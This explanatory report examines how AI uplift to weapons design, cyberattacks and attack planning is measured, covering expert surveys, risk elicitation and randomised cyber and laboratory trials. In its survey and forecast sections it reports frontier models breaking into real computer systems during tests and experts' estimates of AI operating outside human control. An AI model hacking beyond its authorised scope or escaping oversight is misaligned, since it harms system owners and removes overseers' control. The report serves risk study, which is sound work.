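# How much frontier AI speeds up technical design, reverse engineering and attack planning: expert expectations and the evidence

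## What uplift means and how it is calculated

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build them, and people use them to write software, work through technical problems, read long documents and draft plans. Many can also work as agents, acting through software tools over many steps with little or no human direction. These abilities help people such as structural engineers and hospital managers, but they could also help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or prepare an attack. AI companies and governments therefore try to measure uplift, the usual name for the difference a model makes to the people who have it.

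Uplift is the difference an AI system makes to what a person or group can achieve. What they would have achieved without it is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, because a person who has done a task with AI cannot then do it for the first time without AI. Researchers estimate it from a control group, the trial participants who work without the AI system being tested.

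Measured uplift depends heavily on what the control group is allowed to use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies and found that this varies widely. Some studies allow the control group only basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or different software. The same model will show less uplift against a search engine that already gives AI-written answers than against the search engine of five years ago. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the capability levels that call for stronger safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm), uses a fixed date. It compares a model's help with biological and chemical work to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This keeps the baseline constant, but nobody is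 limited to 2021 tools any more. Updating the baseline creates a different problem, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem, because each new model looks like a small step over the last while the absolute level keeps rising.

"Uplift" has no agreed meaning, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models and is now called the AI Security Institute, applies the term to harmful tasks and bad actors. Anthropic's usage also centres on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without defining a method. OpenAI, when it uses the word, means the change from one model version to another. *Principles and Guidelines*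 prefers "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes that AI helps, and some trials have found that it did not. "Uplift" remains in common use, and it does little harm as long as the value can be zero or negative.

### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do on a test, often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. A very capable model can still fail to help its user, who may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, or may already be able to do the task without the model. A benchmark score therefore cannot replace a trial with human participants.

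The risk of harm depends on intent, resources and defences as well as uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats a model's capability as neutral in itself, and as risky only through what some actor intends and does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that many terrorist groups are decentralised and short of resources, that few of their members are elite scientists or engineers, and that experiments expose them to surveillance. CSIS also says that AI lets less-trained people do things that once took experts, so the shortage of skill may not protect anyone for long. A trial that finds large uplift among students does not measure these other factors. A modest uplift spread over many people who already have a motive could raise risk more than a large uplift for people who have none.

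### Three kinds of work

Technical design means producing a specification for a working artefact that meets stated requirements and limits. For example, a shelf bracket might have to hold 40 kilograms, weigh no more than 300 grams and be made on a particular press. The design is a drawing that gives the bracket's dimensions, material and tolerances. It succeeds if a workshop can make the bracket from it without asking further questions and the bracket holds the load.

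Reverse engineering means figuring out how a program, chip or device works from the finished product. Suppose a weather station has twenty years of readings in a file format that its maker, now defunct, never documented. An engineer studies the files until she knows which part of each record holds the temperature and which holds the date. She has finished when a colleague can use her description to write a program that reads files she hasn't studied.

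Operational planning means choosing the aims, methods, resources, timing and sequence of an operation. For example, a city library moving 200,000 books to a new building while staying open must decide which floors to move first, how many vans to hire and what to do if a lift breaks down. The result is a plan that the staff can carry out with the resources they have.

Answers get harder to mark further down this list. A simulator or a test rig can check the bracket, and the description of the weather files can be compared with their true format. Only the move itself can test the library's plan, so studies of planning rely on human judges, who may score a plan highly because it reads well.

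### The measures

Suppose that 100 people attempt a task without AI and 20 succeed, while another 100 people like them attempt it with AI and 30 succeed. The difference in success rate is 10 percentage points. The ratio of success rates is 30/20, or 1.5. (With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten.)

The difference in percentage points and the ratio can't be worked out from each other alone. A rise from 2 in 100 to 12 in 100 is 10 points and a ratio of 6, while a rise from 80 to 90 is also 10 points but a ratio of only 1.125. Similarly, a ratio of 1.5 fits both a 1-point rise from 2 to 3 and a 30-point rise from 60 to 90. Someone who wants to know how many more people can now do a task needs the difference and the starting rate.

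Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the gain in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They prefer to measure it as a ratio, U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone). If nobody succeeds alone, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the task really was impossible without AI, but in a small trial a zero may only mean that the control group was small, and a single chance success in that group would make U finite.

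The ratio also has a ceiling, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. In the example above, where 20 in 100 people succeed unaided, the ratio would reach 5 only if everyone with AI succeeded. If more than 20% of the control group succeeds, no model can reach that threshold on success rate.

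Uplift can also be calculated as a ratio of times. If people need ten hours without AI and four with it, the speed-up is 2.5. This ratio can mislead because only people who finish have a finishing time. Suppose 20 people finish without AI, in ten hours on average. With AI, 20 people of the same ability finish in eight hours, and ten weaker people, who would have failed without it, finish in twenty. The average with AI is twelve hours, so AI appears to have slowed people down, even though it made the abler people faster and helped ten more to finish.

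Quality scores, usually marks from expert graders, catch improvements that a pass or fail would miss. However, the ratio between two scores depends on the number at which the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 10, a rise from 3 to 6 is a ratio of 2. If the same scale is numbered from 0 to 9, the rise is from 2 to 5, a ratio of 2.5. The difference is 3 points on both scales. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore overstate the case for quality scores when they hold that a ratio stays comparable across tasks whether the underlying measure is accuracy, items per minute or a quality score.

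### Faster steps and slower wholes

Most substantial work has many steps, and AI does not help equally with all of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which draws on AI companies' own test reports, calls uplift in biology uneven and "stage-specific". So an uplift figure for one step needs converting before it applies to the whole job.

For time, the conversion is a formula from computing known as Amdahl's Law, which *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) describes as a long-standing way to reason about what extra processors can add:

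total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 60 hours of the work five times faster, those 60 hours shrink to 12, the other 40 are unchanged, and the job takes 52 hours. With f = 0.6 and s = 5, the total speed-up is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, so the total speed-up could not exceed 2.5.

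*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design. If writing the candidate design takes a fifth of the time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1.235 times faster. The limit is 1.25, however fast AI writes the design. These numbers are illustrative, because the one-fifth share is assumed. *Academia x Industry* (2026) uses a measured share for software development, from a 2019 study of 5,928 developers at Microsoft. They spent around 44% of their time on coding, testing and other work that AI can assist. If AI made that work ten times faster, they would be only 1.66 times faster overall. No comparable record of working time exists for chip design.

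The formula assumes that steps happen one after another and that the accelerated share, f, stays fixed. In real projects, people do several things at once, and a model that first speeds up drafting may later speed up checking too, which raises f. *Between Spark and Silicon* acknowledges both limits of its own calculation. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) identifies the part that stays slow as whatever needs fresh human thought, but adds that people can use agents to get through more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing a single problem sooner. A group seeking to misuse AI may therefore still be able to attempt many more operations, even if no single operation gets faster.

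When the steps of a task are independent, their success rates multiply. If a person has a 60% chance at each of five steps, the chance of completing the whole task (end-to-end success) is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the chance at two of the steps rises to 90%, end-to-end success rises to about 17%. That is 2.25 times the original chance, compared with 1.5 times at each improved step, but the gain is under 10 percentage points, compared with 30 at each of those steps. Readers would therefore expect far too much if they saw only the step results, and might be needlessly alarmed if they saw only the ratio for the whole task, since the person still fails about five times in six.

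Multiplying the success rates assumes that the steps are independent, which is a weak assumption. Someone who manages a hard first step is probably good at the next one, which pushes the true figure above the product. Second attempts matter even more. If a person can retry each failed step once with the same odds, a 60% chance of success per step becomes 84%, and the chance of completing five such steps is about 42%. Retrying isn't possible where a mistake ends the whole attempt. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends recording success at several points along a procedure for similar reasons, and some of the practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues wanted the same.

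### Novices, experts and delegation

An AI system may help a novice reach a standard that professionals already meet. Success rate is the natural measure of this uplift, because the worry is that more people can do the task. An expert who would have succeeded anyway shows no change in success rate. AI may still help the expert work faster or achieve a result that was previously out of reach, and those gains appear in completion times and quality scores. Someone may also hand the whole task to an agent. The person's own skill then hardly affects the calculation, and the ceiling on speed nearly disappears because f approaches 1.

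OpenAI builds the same distinction into its thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if it helps novices with a basic technical background create known threats. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the full cycle of work without human intervention. In AI research, a model reaches High if its effect is comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI still used the phrase "without human intervention" in its Critical threshold for cyber threats in August 2026, though it was by then rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

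When a task could be delegated entirely to AI, it is also useful to compare people using AI with the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. If the AI alone would have succeeded 40 times in 100 in the example of 20 and 30 successes, uplift would still be 1.5, because people did better with the AI than without it. The second ratio would be 30/40, or 0.75, because the AI would have done better alone.

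### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how large uplift is in practice:

- Expert judgement: practitioners state what they expect, as when Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 people who work in the field.
- Randomised trials: chance decides who gets the AI system, so a gap between the groups can count as its effect.
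- Matched comparisons: people, people with AI, and AI alone attempt the same task.
- Simulator-scored tests: software checks whether a design meets its requirements.
- Covert tests: the people or company on the receiving end do not know that a test is under way.
- Autonomous agent tests: an agent attempts a whole task with no human help.
- Records of real use: logs and incident reports show what people did with AI, usually with no control group beside them.

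## What experts expect, and how they were asked

Expert judgement is the cheapest evidence about uplift to collect, and for some questions it is the only evidence, because nobody can run a real attack as an experiment. Its value depends on which experts researchers reach and what questions they ask.

### The national security survey

In September 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published a survey covering warfare, cyberattacks, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a halt to developing superintelligent AI until scientists agree it can be done safely. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies expert forecasts.

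The team sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest other people. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the questionnaire, 16 of them in an interview. The questionnaire took 30 to 50 minutes, and the institute offered each person $150. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and those people had served a median of ten years. More than half of participants named technology or technology policy as a main field, and about a third named defence. Only 16% named cybersecurity, and 15% named CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons).

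The 111 respondents are a convenience sample, and nobody knows how they differ from the practitioners the team didn't reach. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think the sample probably contains too many people who already regard AI as an important policy issue. It includes nobody based outside the United States. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured the ones near the top. The foreword, by the institute's chief executive and a retired Air Force general, makes clear that every finding assumes AI could be extraordinarily powerful.

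The survey can therefore show what a well-placed group of American practitioners thinks and how much its members disagree, but it can't show what share of all practitioners hold the same views. It is only indirect evidence about uplift itself, because the reliability of each opinion depends on the cases that person has seen.

The table below lists the findings that bear on the three kinds of work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not reproduce the questionnaire, so the items follow the wording of their findings. The numbers of people are upper limits because each percentage excludes anyone who skipped the question. Reverse engineering does not appear by name in the findings. The closest item is malware analysis, in which an analyst works out what a hostile program does and how.

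| Kind of work | Item | Time frame | Form of answer | People (at most) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical design | AI meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapon development | Now, within 2–3 years, or later | One choice | 25 | 33% now; 37% within 2–3 years; 12% unlikely ever |
| Technical design | AI shifts the balance between offence and defence in biological and chemical weapons | None given | One choice | 25 | 52% offence (32% strongly); 24% rough balance; 12% defence; 12% uncertain |
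| Technical design | Scientific and military innovation could benefit most from AI | None given | Several choices | 111 | 34% |
| Reverse engineering | AI is most likely to improve malware and exploit analysis | Next five years | Several choices | 42 | 45%; 81% chose all defensive capabilities |
| Reverse engineering | Agents can assist experts with analysis | Now | Several choices | 42 | 95% |
| Reverse engineering | Agents can find software vulnerabilities on their own, faster than experts | Now | Several choices | 42 | 92% |
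| Reverse engineering | Agents can match human experts on specific cyber tasks | Now | Several choices | 42 | 82% |
| Reverse engineering and planning | Risk from AI-assisted exploit discovery and weaponisation of vulnerabilities | None given | Rating, critical to low | 42 | 52% critical; 90% critical or high |
| Operational planning | Risk from AI-augmented reconnaissance | None given | Rating, critical to low | 42 | 25% critical |
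| Operational planning | AI lowers the barrier to entry for less-skilled attackers | None given | Top three of a list | 42 | 68% |
| Operational planning | AI speeds up operational decisions beyond human command | None given | Top three of a list | 111 | 62% |
| Operational planning | Intelligence analysis and predictive threat assessment are a leading military opportunity | None given | Several choices | 111 | 61% |

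At least 81% of respondents expect AI to improve malware analysis, because that share said it was very likely to improve every defensive capability on the list. The 45% figure is only the share who selected malware analysis individually, and some of them evidently also chose the option covering every capability.

The experts agreed most about today's agents, but their answers concern capability rather than uplift over an analyst's previous tools. An agent that saved an analyst ten minutes would count as assisting with analysis. Matching an expert on "specific" tasks is a higher bar, but we can't tell from the answer which tasks or how many.

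The ranking questions don't measure how large an effect people expect. A respondent who thinks AI will make it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to get started and one who thinks it will remove every obstacle could both put the lower barrier to entry in their top three, as long as they think the other listed problems are smaller. The 68% who ranked it there may therefore expect effects of very different sizes. Only two other problems had comparable support: attacks that come faster than defenders can respond (70%) and the number of attacks (57%).

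The specialist sections are even less reliable because so few people answered them. In the cyber section, 57% expected AI to favour attackers, which is about 24 of 42 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. In the chemical and biological section, 52% said that AI favours offence, which is 13 of 25 people, and the margin would be about 20 points. Some of the 42 people in the cyber section must also have been answering outside their main field, because so few people in the whole sample named cybersecurity as theirs.

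Most of the specialists accepted that AI can already help to design pathogens, but many called design the easy part and said that the real obstacles were production, dispersal and a workable plan. They disagreed about whether to worry more about small groups or state programmes. On research with both peaceful and harmful uses, 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the problem in biology, compared with 41% in chemistry.

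Forty-two people answered the nuclear section, which covered deterrence, arms control, and AI in the systems that warn of attacks and carry orders. Half were concerned about putting AI into command and control. The risks respondents ranked highest were wrong or ambiguous recommendations and too much trust in the machine under time pressure. None of the findings are about AI helping to build a nuclear weapon.

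The warfare questions on planning are mostly about speed. Respondents' top concern was that AI would speed up military decisions until commanders lost control of them. That would require faster planning, but the plans might be no better, and a group without trained staff might still be unable to make one. Respondents did see decision support and logistics as opportunities, and only 2% thought that AI offered the US military no significant ones. When asked what would hold the military back, they pointed to staff who don't understand AI, data that different systems can't share, and slow purchasing, none of which a better model would fix.

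*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, reports that 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, which is an early part of planning many operations. Only 6% ranked it among the top three threats. The release treats this gap as a possible failure to see the danger, but respondents could choose only three threats and may have thought three others were worse.

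Respondents gave numerical probabilities only for broader questions. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. The press release reported this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen, which is a different claim, because the median could be 33% even if every respondent thought the event unlikely.

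The survey closed before companies disclosed, in July and August 2026, that frontier models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Its lead author says in the release that she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

### From test scores to probabilities

Opinions about whether AI is a "critical risk" are hard to compare and can't be used in a calculation. Some researchers therefore ask experts for numbers, using a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Usually each expert makes a private estimate, discusses it with the others and then revises it.

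Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used this procedure to turn benchmark results into a probability. They imagined a cybercrime group attacking a large company, divided the attack into six components and asked experts about one, creating and deploying malware. They told the experts to assume that the group had succeeded at the earlier steps and could use the model's full capabilities without safeguards. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

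The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. Its makers recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, which gives a rough scale of difficulty. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles whose fastest times ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

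With the models of late 2024, experts put the chance of completing the step at 30–35%, which is 5 to 10 percentage points above the 25% baseline, or 1.2 to 1.4 times as high. With a model able to solve the whole benchmark, they put it at 40–65%, which is 15 to 40 points above the baseline, or 1.6 to 2.6 times as high. The second range is now more relevant because models have improved a great deal since the workshop. Both ranges cover only this step and assume the earlier ones succeeded, so they are not the chance that an attack succeeds.

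The sample was tiny. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted. The published estimates come from seven people, only five of whom covered the three harder puzzles. Discussion moved 25 of the 29 estimates by 5 percentage points or less. The largest change, from 75% to 30% on the easiest puzzle, seems to reflect a misunderstanding that the discussion cleared up.

Participants also discussed the puzzles in two separate groups, and this did not bring the groups' estimates closer together. On the fourth puzzle, the gap between the groups' average estimates grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. On the hardest puzzle, the three people in Group A gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while both people in Group B gave 38%. The average of those five estimates is 58%, which is not close to any of them.

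Members of Group A reasoned that a model that solves hard puzzles would greatly help criminal groups, many of which have limited technical skill. Group B replied that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to get good work out of a model. Both groups had read the same material about the puzzles but disagreed about how much the ability to solve them would help in practice. Another benchmark of the same kind would not resolve that disagreement.

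The procedure may also have pushed the estimates up. Experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. They also knew the 25% baseline, and no estimate fell below it. An expert who thought AI would waste the criminals' time would have had to go against both cues.

### From one step to a whole attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went on to model complete attacks. They built nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states, and calculated a yearly loss in dollars for each:

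expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per successful attack

As a made-up example, if 100 groups each made 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeeded, and each success caused a loss of $200,000, losses would total $10 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by a fifth, the total would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Estimates from experts who expect AI to help only modestly with each factor may therefore imply a large rise in total losses.

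The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing several steps. Murray and colleagues asked for the chance of each step given success at the one before, which avoids treating the steps as independent. The baseline was meant to describe attackers with no significant help from AI, and came from older data on real attacks and from expert review. For the other estimates, experts imagined attackers with full access to a model that could solve particular tasks from Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

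Each volunteer expert had to make up to 50 estimates for a single scenario, giving a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a statement of confidence for each one. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

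For all nine scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, descriptions of five imaginary specialists and asking it to estimate as each of them would. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Where human and simulated experts estimated the same thing, they gave similar probabilities. The simulated figures were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, the simulated estimates were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If all three quantities were 70% lower, their product would be 0.3³, or less than 3% of the human figure. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

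That doesn't show that the humans were right, because a few very high values pulled their average above the range that held the middle half of results. The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from the group's average has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between that distance and the width of the range for each expert, and it varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, possibly because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer however capable the model was supposed to be.

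With the AI of autumn 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur email fraud, where the simulated experts thought models already helped to write personal messages and gather information on victims. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, although many practitioners expect it to help the unskilled most. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of a change. The simulated experts expected limited infrastructure and the risk of detection to keep that number low.

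Estimated risk fell in the scenarios for espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the simulated experts thought the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. The second is that, although the experts expected this effect to be small, small falls multiply, so a 10% fall in each of four factors cuts the total by about a third.

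The other explanation is that many baseline figures had a long tail of unlikely but very large values, which the simulated experts often replaced with a narrow, even range. If the baseline loss is $10 million nine times in ten and $100 million the tenth time, the average is $19 million. An estimator who writes "about $10 million, give or take $2 million" cuts that average almost in half, perhaps without believing that anything has improved. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers, especially as no human panel estimated either scenario.

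Murray and colleagues rightly describe their results as illustrative, not as forecasts, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing where people disagree. In the ransomware scenario, the humans and the simulated experts disagreed mainly about how many attackers there would be and how much damage they would do.

### Forecasts of a biological catastrophe

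In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, to estimate the yearly chance that human action would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

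The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% a year is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the risk over ten years would rise from about 3% to about 14%. These estimates reflect intent, resources, defences and how the disease would spread, as well as technical help, so two experts could agree completely about how much AI adds to a person's laboratory skill and still give very different answers.

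The estimate is also almost impossible to check. If the true annual risk were 1.5%, more than 98 years out of 100 would pass without such an epidemic, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against the estimate.

### The case for large gains, and the replies

The argument for expecting AI to make weapons-related engineering much easier within a few years starts with the fact that models already match specialists on some technical tasks and are improving fast. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that the median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain by 2032. The argument also holds that many people who want to do harm lack technical skill. If a model supplies it, more of them will succeed, and those who would have succeeded anyway can try more often. One respondent warned against reading "today's limits into tomorrow's capabilities".

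Those who doubt this often answer that design is a small part of the job, because an attacker with a good design still needs equipment, materials and practical skill to build it. This is a serious objection for physical weapons, but less so than it may seem. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of producing a sound design and a 4% chance of carrying out everything after it. Perfect design help would raise the overall chance from 2% to 4%. That person would still almost certainly fail, but the number of successes across many such people would double. The objection also depends on AI helping only with design. If a model can help a novice with the practical steps, the 4% rises as well, and randomised laboratory trials are the way to find out whether it can.

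Another common objection is that models are unreliable. Several survey respondents said that someone who knows the subject has to check a model's output in detail, which a novice can't do. How much this matters depends on how easily the work can be checked. A programmer can see whether a program works by running it, so a wrong answer wastes only a few minutes, but an error in a laboratory procedure may not show up for weeks.

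Group B objects that real work is messier than a puzzle. That objection was strong when people mostly used models by typing questions into a chat window, but it is weaker now that agents can work through a series of connected problems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude from the incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 that AI can hack from start to finish on its own. We can't tell from this how often an agent would succeed for a criminal, but such work is no longer out of reach.

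Cyberattacks also need less ingenuity than people tend to assume. One respondent in the cyber section wrote, "I don't think AI systems will break security", but expected them to be very efficient at exploiting gaps that most organisations already have. Others pointed to water systems, rural power companies and town services, which often have few staff to defend them. A model can help attackers a lot by finding existing weaknesses faster, without devising new attacks. Finding weaknesses faster also helps defenders, and 88% of the cyber group expected AI to bring them significant or transformational gains. Attackers may still benefit first, because AI can find a weakness in minutes and a small organisation can take a long time to fix it.

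The case for large near-term gains is therefore strongest for software, where results can be checked quickly and nothing physical has to be made, and weaker for biological and chemical weapons. The survey provides little evidence either way about operational planning. A US government test in which experts judged attack plans is more directly relevant to that question than anything in the survey.

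### How good have the forecasts been?

Experts have sometimes greatly underestimated AI progress. Their median forecast for 2026 scores on a difficult coding benchmark was 14%, but a model soon scored 33%. Most forecasters in the biology survey did not expect AI to match the team of virologists before 2030, but results published with the survey suggested that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

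The benchmark results show that experts underestimated what models would be able to do, but not whether they also underestimated uplift. An uplift estimate also depends on a judgement about how much difference those abilities make to a person. The benchmarks don't test that judgement, which could be too low, about right or too high.

In the malware workshop, underestimating the models would have distorted Group A's uplift forecasts much more than Group B's. Suppose an expert expected models to get no further than the third puzzle, but they solved the fifth. Group A's average estimate of the criminals' chance of success was 39% if models got as far as the third puzzle and 72% if they got as far as the fifth, so the expert would have missed a rise of 33 points. Group B's averages were 30% and 38%, a rise of only 8 points. Correcting an uplift forecast for a wrong benchmark prediction therefore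 requires first choosing which group's estimates to use.

A model's test score can also rise without the model becoming much more useful to people. Test tasks are clearly stated and come with everything needed to solve them, and the model may have trained on similar ones. Users' alternatives to the model also improve, so scores can rise every year while uplift stays the same.

In the biological forecast, the 1.5% yearly risk may not be the experts' estimate for today, even though AI apparently met the condition years early. Many of them were probably picturing the 2030s when they answered, with whatever laboratory equipment, defences and AI tools they expected to exist by then. They might have given a different figure for the same test result in 2025.

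Forecasters also get much less feedback on uplift than on benchmarks. A benchmark forecast turns out right or wrong within months, and forecasters can adjust. The workshop's experts have no way to learn the criminals' true chance of success, so their estimates may be badly wrong in the same direction for years without being corrected.

Still, when models beat a benchmark forecast, some experts should change their minds. Those who expected little uplift because they thought models couldn't do the technical work no longer have that reason. Group B's doubts rested on the difference between puzzles and real operations, so puzzle scores can't settle them. That would require observing people attempt the work with and without a model.

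## Randomised trials in cyberattack and laboratory tasks

Comparing people who use a model with people who don't can mislead if they chose their own group. A three-day hacking contest called NeuroGrid let teams register as AI-assisted or human-only. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. AI may have caused that gap, but a team that can connect a model to its hacking tools is probably more skilled and committed than the average entrant, and might have done better anyway.

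Press reports of the contest differ on who gained most. Help Net Security reported that the AI advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) described large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Sorting teams by rank differs from sorting them by skill, because a team's rank depends partly on how much AI helped it.

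Random assignment removes this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the AI, skilled and determined people are equally likely to land in either group, as are people with any other quality the researchers didn't think to measure. Only chance can then make the groups differ, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance would plausibly produce. They usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20. They also give a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

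Participants in a randomised trial may still differ from real attackers. Random assignment also guards against bias only when researchers compare the whole groups. If they compare only the people who finished, the result can be biased, because AI may have changed who finished.

### The RAND cyberattack trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-experts carry out cyberattacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and published it that May as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They recruited 157 people in several skill tiers, from novices to technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Only half could use AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and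 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants attempted three attack chains on practice systems, each a series of questions. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software weaknesses. People used the models as chatbots and had eight hours, according to RAND's follow-up to the trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

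The gains in completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant in every skill tier. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of skill levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones, but they call the evidence limited. To illustrate why with a hypothetical split, if half of the 157 participants had been novices, about 39 would have worked with AI and 39 without it. With completion rates near 50%, the confidence interval around an 18-point gap would run from about −4 to +40 points. The interval around the 13-point difference between novices and technical participants would be wider, at about 30 points either way.

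A gap like this could also arise if technical participants were often able to finish the easiest chain without help, which would leave them less room to improve. They had plenty of room to improve on the harder chains, but hardly anyone finished those.

Novices gained most on the first questions of the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave some people basic skills, or enough motivation to carry on, rather than simply making them better at every step. People who pass the first question only with AI's help are probably weaker than those who would have passed anyway, and more likely to get stuck later. If nobody can manage the later steps, doubling the number of people who start produces no completed attacks. However, a real attacker isn't limited to eight hours, and someone who would have given up on the first evening may now keep going for weeks. RAND advises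 companies to keep fixing known weaknesses and to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures exclude everyone who failed, so they may understate how much AI sped up the more able participants.

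The model refused to answer half of the participants with AI at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with at least some of their safeguards working. That is the right measure for products that ordinary customers use, but it may understate the uplift for an attacker who has a model that doesn't refuse.

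### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial in a laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks on their own. The tasks stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials that could not cause disease.

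Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the team blocked their access to AI tools, including the AI-written summaries in search engines. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies add to catch dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the team randomly assigned them to a group. Nobody received any laboratory teaching beyond safety training.

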